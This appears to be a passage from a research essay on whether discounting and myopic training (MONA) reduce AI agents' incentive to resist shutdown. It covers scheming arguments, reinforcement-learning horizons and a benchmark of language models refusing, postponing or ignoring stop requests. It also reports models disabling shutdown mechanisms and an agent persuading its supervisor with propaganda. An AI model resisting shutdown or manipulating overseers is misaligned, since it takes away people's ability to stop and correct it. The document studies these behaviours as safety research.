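Other critics expect capable agents to acquire long-term aims however developers train them. To win approval on a long project, an agent has to predict distant outcomes and choose actions that bring them about. These critics doubt that training can produce that skill without also making the agent care about the outcomes. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop aims that reach beyond the training episode. He includes in this category training on short episodes meant to induce long-term optimisation, which could describe MONA.

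Such aims could also appear after training. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an ambitious goal might arise by chance, from an especially ambitious task, or when a reward-seeking AI finds that seeking reward makes no sense in deployment and starts to reflect on what to do instead.

Supporters can reply that knowledge and goals are separable. A machine could, without contradiction, understand next year's parcel market perfectly and still prefer sorting one parcel now to sorting a hundred tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues still accept part of the objection. They say MONA gives an agent no incentive to reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits its future selves to them, but training might happen to favour agents that would.

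The experiments cannot settle this dispute because the learners Krueger and colleagues tested in the dilemma were too simple to have long-term aims, and the language model in the MONA experiments acted for only two steps at a time. A better test would be to train a capable agent on long tasks with γ = 0, then check whether it gives up immediate reward to avoid being stopped.

### An overseer who values continued operation

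An agent that maximizes only its next reward can still pursue long-term outcomes if that reward reflects their value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces the best long-term policy if the overseer's approval equals the expected value of the next state under that policy. They offer this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but it also means that γ = 0 offers no protection if the overseer's ratings copy a long-term value function.

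Suppose the overseer of a parcel machine calculates approval as the discounted reward still to come at γ = 0.99. Sorting a parcel and staying on then scores 1 + 99 = 100, and switching off scores 0. If an operator is about to stop the machine after the current parcel, cancelling the stop scores 99. The machine should therefore give up as much as 99 in immediate reward to cancel it, as an ordinary machine with a horizon of 100 steps would, even though its own γ is 0. Mixing value into the reward misled the agents described earlier because their long horizons also made them count the same future again at each step, whereas a one-step agent counts it only once.

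Subtracting γ times the best score available in the next state converts a one-step score back into an ordinary reward. For the sorting machine, this gives 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1, the original reward per parcel. An ordinary agent trained on that reward at γ = 0.99 should therefore choose the same actions as a one-step agent trained on the scores, provided that neither can influence how the scores are given.

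An overseer can have this effect without calculating any sums. Suppose a depot manager dislikes downtime and gives a rating of 5 to anything that keeps the machine running and 0 to anything that lets it stop. Even at γ = 0, the machine would give up as much as 5 in immediate reward to stay on. Its horizon can't be shortened further, so removing this preference requires changing the manager's ratings.

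Approval has an advantage here because the manager can change the ratings selectively. In ordinary training, the value of running automatically passes to every action that keeps the machine running, including pressing a button that cancels a shutdown. Under MONA, the overseer decides which actions get the credit. If the manager rates sorting at 5 and cancelling a shutdown at −100, the machine should sort parcels and leave the button alone.

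That works only if the manager recognises what an action is for. The manager might approve a request for a backup battery as sensible maintenance, even though the battery makes the machine harder to switch off. Looking further ahead would help the manager spot this, but could also expose the manager to persuasion. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo in which an agent plans a novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, while one who does not read it is worse at judging where the plan leads.

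The safest of Farquhar and colleagues' methods avoids some of this difficulty. The manager rates an action by how much it would help if they had to finish the work themselves. If they would stop when the operator asked, they have no reason to give the machine credit for cancelling a shutdown, unlike a manager who rates it by how many parcels it goes on to sort.

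## Language models: how training is discounted and what shutdown tests show

MONA trains a language model with a horizon of one step, whereas most developers do not discount future rewards. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all software for training language models by reinforcement learning sets γ to 1, and developers rarely try other values.

Values stay finite without discounting because a language model's episodes end, and they stay small because its reward usually comes only once, at the end. Suppose an agent has to fix a software bug, and earns 1 if the fix passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Without discounting, it makes no difference when the reward arrives, so

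value of running = probability of eventual success

An agent with a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 for success loses 0.6 in expected reward if an operator permanently stops it, whether it needed five more turns or 500. A parcel-sorting machine that earns 1 per parcel, with γ = 1, would lose 500 if it were stopped with 500 parcels left to sort.

As the agent runs, the value rises towards 1 in attempts that go well and falls towards 0 in attempts that go badly. If the agent's estimates are accurate, their average over all attempts stays at the overall success rate from start to finish, so the value does not build up over time either.

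A value of at most 1 can still be a strong incentive, because success may be the only thing that training rewards. If an agent can cancel an interruption during training and finish the job, cancelling has a positive advantage, as it did for the parcel machine. Unlike the parcel machine's incentive, this one ends with the task, because the agent gets no more reward for staying on once it has submitted its fix.

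### What counts as a step

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, describe three ways to divide a model's work into actions. An action can be a single token, a whole reply or the entire interaction. The choice determines what a discount factor does. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns of 100 tokens each and earns a single reward at the end.

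| What counts as one action | Actions in the episode | Share of the reward credited to the first action at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A token | 4,000 | Practically 0% |
| A reply | 40 | 68% |
| The whole interaction | 1 | 100% |

If the whole interaction counts as one action, there are no later steps to discount, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. Liu and colleagues point out that this removes any incentive to finish quickly.

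*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers training at a lower γ and raising it gradually to 1, but rejects the idea as impractical because the signal for whether a language model's answer is right usually comes only at the end, and discounting would shrink it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* treats this shrinkage as a possible benefit, since smaller rewards for longer answers would encourage brevity without a separate penalty. Which view is right depends largely on what counts as a step. On a long task, a γ of 0.99 per reply is a mild penalty, while 0.99 per token removes nearly all the credit for how the task began.

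### Training without a critic

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares the results:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, and a success after 10 turns counts as much as one after 40.

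GRPO has no critic that estimates the value of continuing to run, so the policy cannot learn a preference for staying active from such an estimate. The policy could still learn to avoid interruptions if attempts in which the agent avoided one succeeded more often, because GRPO would reinforce the avoidance along with everything else in those attempts.

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes training of this kind for a Korean model. Its developers first trained it with GRPO as a general agent, in attempts that averaged 11 turns and 4,000 tokens. They then trained it on software engineering, where attempts averaged 40 turns and 37,000 tokens. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for doing the task well, using the right format and answering in the right language. The developers compared eight attempts at a time in the first stage and 16 in the second, because the model succeeds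 less often at software tasks and a small group might contain no successes to learn from.

Training can still be biased by length when γ is 1. A common version of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in the attempt. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens then receives a tenth as much penalty per token as one of 1,000 tokens, which can favour long failures over short ones. Liu and colleagues corrected this bias in the version they tested.

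Some developers do train critics, including those of T1 and KAT-Coder-V2.5, described earlier. NAVER Cloud also used PPO, which normally has a critic, to fit its model to people's preferences. In that stage, a separate model scores each answer on its own, so the return includes nothing from later turns, even at γ = 1. The score can still reflect what someone expects to happen later, as MONA's approval can.

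Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, recounts that Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires in 2023 and found that models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. If that training scored single answers, as is usual, the preference cannot have come from rewards accumulated over a long run.

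### Rewards at every turn

The value of running is limited to 1 only if the agent receives no reward before the task ends. If it also received 0.1 for each correctly formatted reply, it could collect 4 over 40 turns, four times the reward for success. With γ = 1, only the limit on turns would cap the value of running.

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO worked well on single questions but fell behind in games that gave a reward after each turn, because it could not distinguish good turns from bad ones. They recommend a version of REINFORCE that calculates a discounted return for each turn, subtracts the average return of the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation. It needs no critic, allows any discount factor, and performed about as well as PPO and GRPO, or better, in the eight environments they compared.

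Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks large values but keeps their order, so an agent that earned 0.1 per turn would still score higher for a 40-turn attempt than for an otherwise identical 10-turn one.

### Discount factors and the length of runs

Liu and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with several values of the discount factor γ. The model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it was told whether the number was larger or smaller. Halving the remaining range each time finds the number within six guesses. Training with smaller values of γ led the model to take fewer turns and move towards this strategy.

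If winning is the only reward, a win at γ = 1 is worth 1 whether it comes on the sixth guess or the 25th. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.59 on the sixth guess and 0.08 on the 25th.

This is direct evidence that a shorter horizon can make a language model finish sooner, but weaker evidence about interruptions, because the model ended its games early by winning them. A model about to make the winning guess loses the whole reward if someone stops it, whatever its discount factor.

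*Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) reports longer runs at higher discount factors in four more realistic settings. Its method, exploration-aware policy optimization (EAPO), trains an agent to try an action just to see what it reveals, make a note of the result, and go back. The table gives the average number of steps per task.

| Discount factor γ | Household tasks in text | Online shopping | Android apps | Desktop programs |
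|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

Raising γ from 0.5 to 1.0 more than tripled the length of runs in every setting, and at least about half of the increase came as γ rose from 0.9 to 1.0. The exact size of the increases is uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper reports EAPO averages of 58.5 steps for the household tasks and 33.2 for shopping.

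These results say little about the value of running, because of where the discount factor enters. EAPO gives a reward for exploration equal to the larger of two quantities:

usefulness of what the agent already knows

γ² × usefulness of what it would know after exploring

Hua and colleagues square γ because exploring takes at least one step to see something new and another to use it. At γ = 0.5, exploring raises the reward only if it makes the agent's knowledge more than four times as useful. At γ = 0.9, the knowledge has to become about 1.23 times as useful, and at γ = 1 any improvement is enough. The agents ran for longer at higher γ because training discounted the reward for gathering information less heavily. At the highest discount factors, the agents collected irrelevant details that led to worse decisions, and Hua and colleagues settled on 0.9.

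*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) varies the length of the training material instead of the discount factor. It compares command-line agents trained with horizons labelled 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The 4K agent tended to give up too soon. The 16K agent was the best at recovering from errors in tasks that required recovery, but it also continued when it should have stopped. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and averaged 23.1.

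In failed attempts at another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or got stuck in repeated corrections. This resembles an attachment to running, because the agent had learned to persist and did so even when it no longer helped. But it may have failed to recognise that its work was good enough. Nobody told it to stop, so the experiment cannot distinguish an agent that is bad at judging when its work is finished from one that would resist an instruction to stop.

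### Telling agents to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to instructions to stop. They cut recordings of agents at work at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop, and had a model continue from there. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in existing software; Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which they carry out tasks on a command line; and SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between software developers and coding agents.

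The experiment used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six versions of the request, ten positions and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from a trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on with the task. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

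They had also run a smaller version on the two benchmarks without any signatures, in which the request arrived as ordinary text.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
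| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of the signature check, because a response that neither registered a decision nor attempted any work counted as non-compliant in the runs without a check but not in the main runs. If we instead count every response that did not register a stop as non-compliant, the average rate still roughly doubles without the check, from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench.

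Ignoring an unsigned shutdown request can also be the right thing to do, because an attacker might have planted it. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding shutdown requests in files and query results that agents read during their tasks. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests, Grok for 15, Fable for one and Qwen for none. Fable and Qwen were also among the models that most often carried on after a genuine unsigned request on Terminal-Bench. Their failure to stop may therefore reflect reluctance to shut down or caution about whose orders to follow.

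A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses from the main runs by the reason the agent gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses to postpone | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
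| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Anything else | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

In nearly half of the non-compliant responses to a plain instruction to stop on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose to postpone. Such responses look more like confusion about the available commands than resistance. Other responses are harder to excuse as confusion. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi checked the signature and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

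The sorting scheme had no category for wanting to keep running for its own sake, so any such response would fall under "anything else". Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a response. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

The different wordings of the requests give a rough version of the devaluation test described at the start. In one version, the agent learned that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This removed the reason to finish the task but not the opportunity to keep running. An agent that cared about the task should then stop readily, while one that cared about staying active should resist as much as before. In the main runs, non-compliance was lowest with this version in all three settings, at 0.5% on SWE-bench, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on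 SWE-chat. With a scheduled shutdown that left the task's value intact, the rates were 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2%.

This fits agents acting to finish their work better than agents acting to keep running. The requests differed in several ways at once, however, so the test can't cleanly separate the two explanations. In the runs without signatures, agents disobeyed an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer even less often than they disobeyed a task cancellation.

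One warning told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget and ordered it to stop, but often had the opposite effect. Kimi responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In the runs without signatures, agents failed to comply with this version more often than with any other, in 20.6% of SWE-bench tests and 31.1% of Terminal-Bench tests.

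### Whether resistance depends on timing

The effect of an interruption's timing should depend on how the agent is rewarded. An agent that earns reward at every turn has less to lose as its time runs out, like the parcel machine with a deadline, so it should resist most at the beginning. An agent rewarded only for completing the task has more to lose near the end if its work is going well. It also has more reason to carry on if it expects the operator to enforce the request soon and needs only one more turn to finish.

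The next table shows how the non-compliance rate changed with position. The figures for each half are simple averages of five tenths.

| Test | First tenth | First half | Second half | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with check | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, no check | 2.3% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, with check | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, no check | 14.8% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 22.9% |

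Non-compliance was higher late in the recording in three of the four tests. On SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout.

The rise in non-compliance on SWE-bench with the check is consistent with a completion reward, but it is based on few responses. The published percentages correspond to 7 non-compliant responses in the first tenth and 25 in the last, out of roughly 2,100 in each. DeepSeek accounts for 13 of the 18 extra responses. Claims that the work was nearly finished rose from none to five, while responses that gave no reason rose from one to 16. A learned tendency to finish tasks may also have caused some of the responses that gave no reason, but the data cannot confirm this.

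The late fall in non-compliance on Terminal-Bench mostly reflects fewer doubts about who sent the request, though it resembles the pattern for an agent that earns reward at every turn. Responses that called the request suspicious fell from 2.8% of all responses in the first tenth to 0.3% in the last. Qwen produced most of them, and its non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. Without these responses, the overall non-compliance rate would have risen slightly, from 1.1% to 1.6%, peaking at about 3.5% just after the middle. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.0% to 8.7%.

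Other features of the design also make the comparison harder to interpret. Position measures how far into the recorded conversation the request came, which may differ from how much of the work was done. The rates combine attempts that were going well with attempts that were failing, and an agent rewarded for completing the task should behave differently in the two cases. Later requests come after more text, which could affect a model's response for reasons unrelated to reward.

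The timing results therefore give little evidence that these models act as if they earned reward for every turn they stay active. The evidence for a completion reward is suggestive at best.

### What tests of finished models leave open

ShutdownMod compares models that differ in size, data, training methods and much else. In a further test with a plain instruction to stop and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did not comply in 44% of 50 SWE-bench tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 5 always complied. The horizon used in training might contribute to this gap, but so might any other difference between the two models.

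The tests also measure only what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. Agents could resist without sacrificing any of their work, so the results do not show how much reward a model would give up to stay active, which is what the discount factor changes in the parcel machine. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two AI judges rated the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be evaluations, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for SWE-chat.

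Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) placed tool-using language models in environments with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Davaripour reports that some of the models interfered with the mechanism while trying to complete an unfinished task. Disabling a shutdown mechanism is more active resistance than ignoring a message, and closer to the parcel machine that blocks its operator. The models' motive, if their behaviour reveals one, still appears to be finishing the task. An agent with a single reward for success would have that motive even though the value of running never exceeded 1.

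No published study appears to have trained copies of one language model at different discount factors and then tested whether they accept shutdown. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained neural-network agents with DReST, but that method leaves the horizon unchanged. The missing experiment could be run with existing tools. The training method that Liu and colleagues recommend works at any discount factor, and Biyani and colleagues' procedure can insert a shutdown request into any recorded run, including runs by agents trained with that method.
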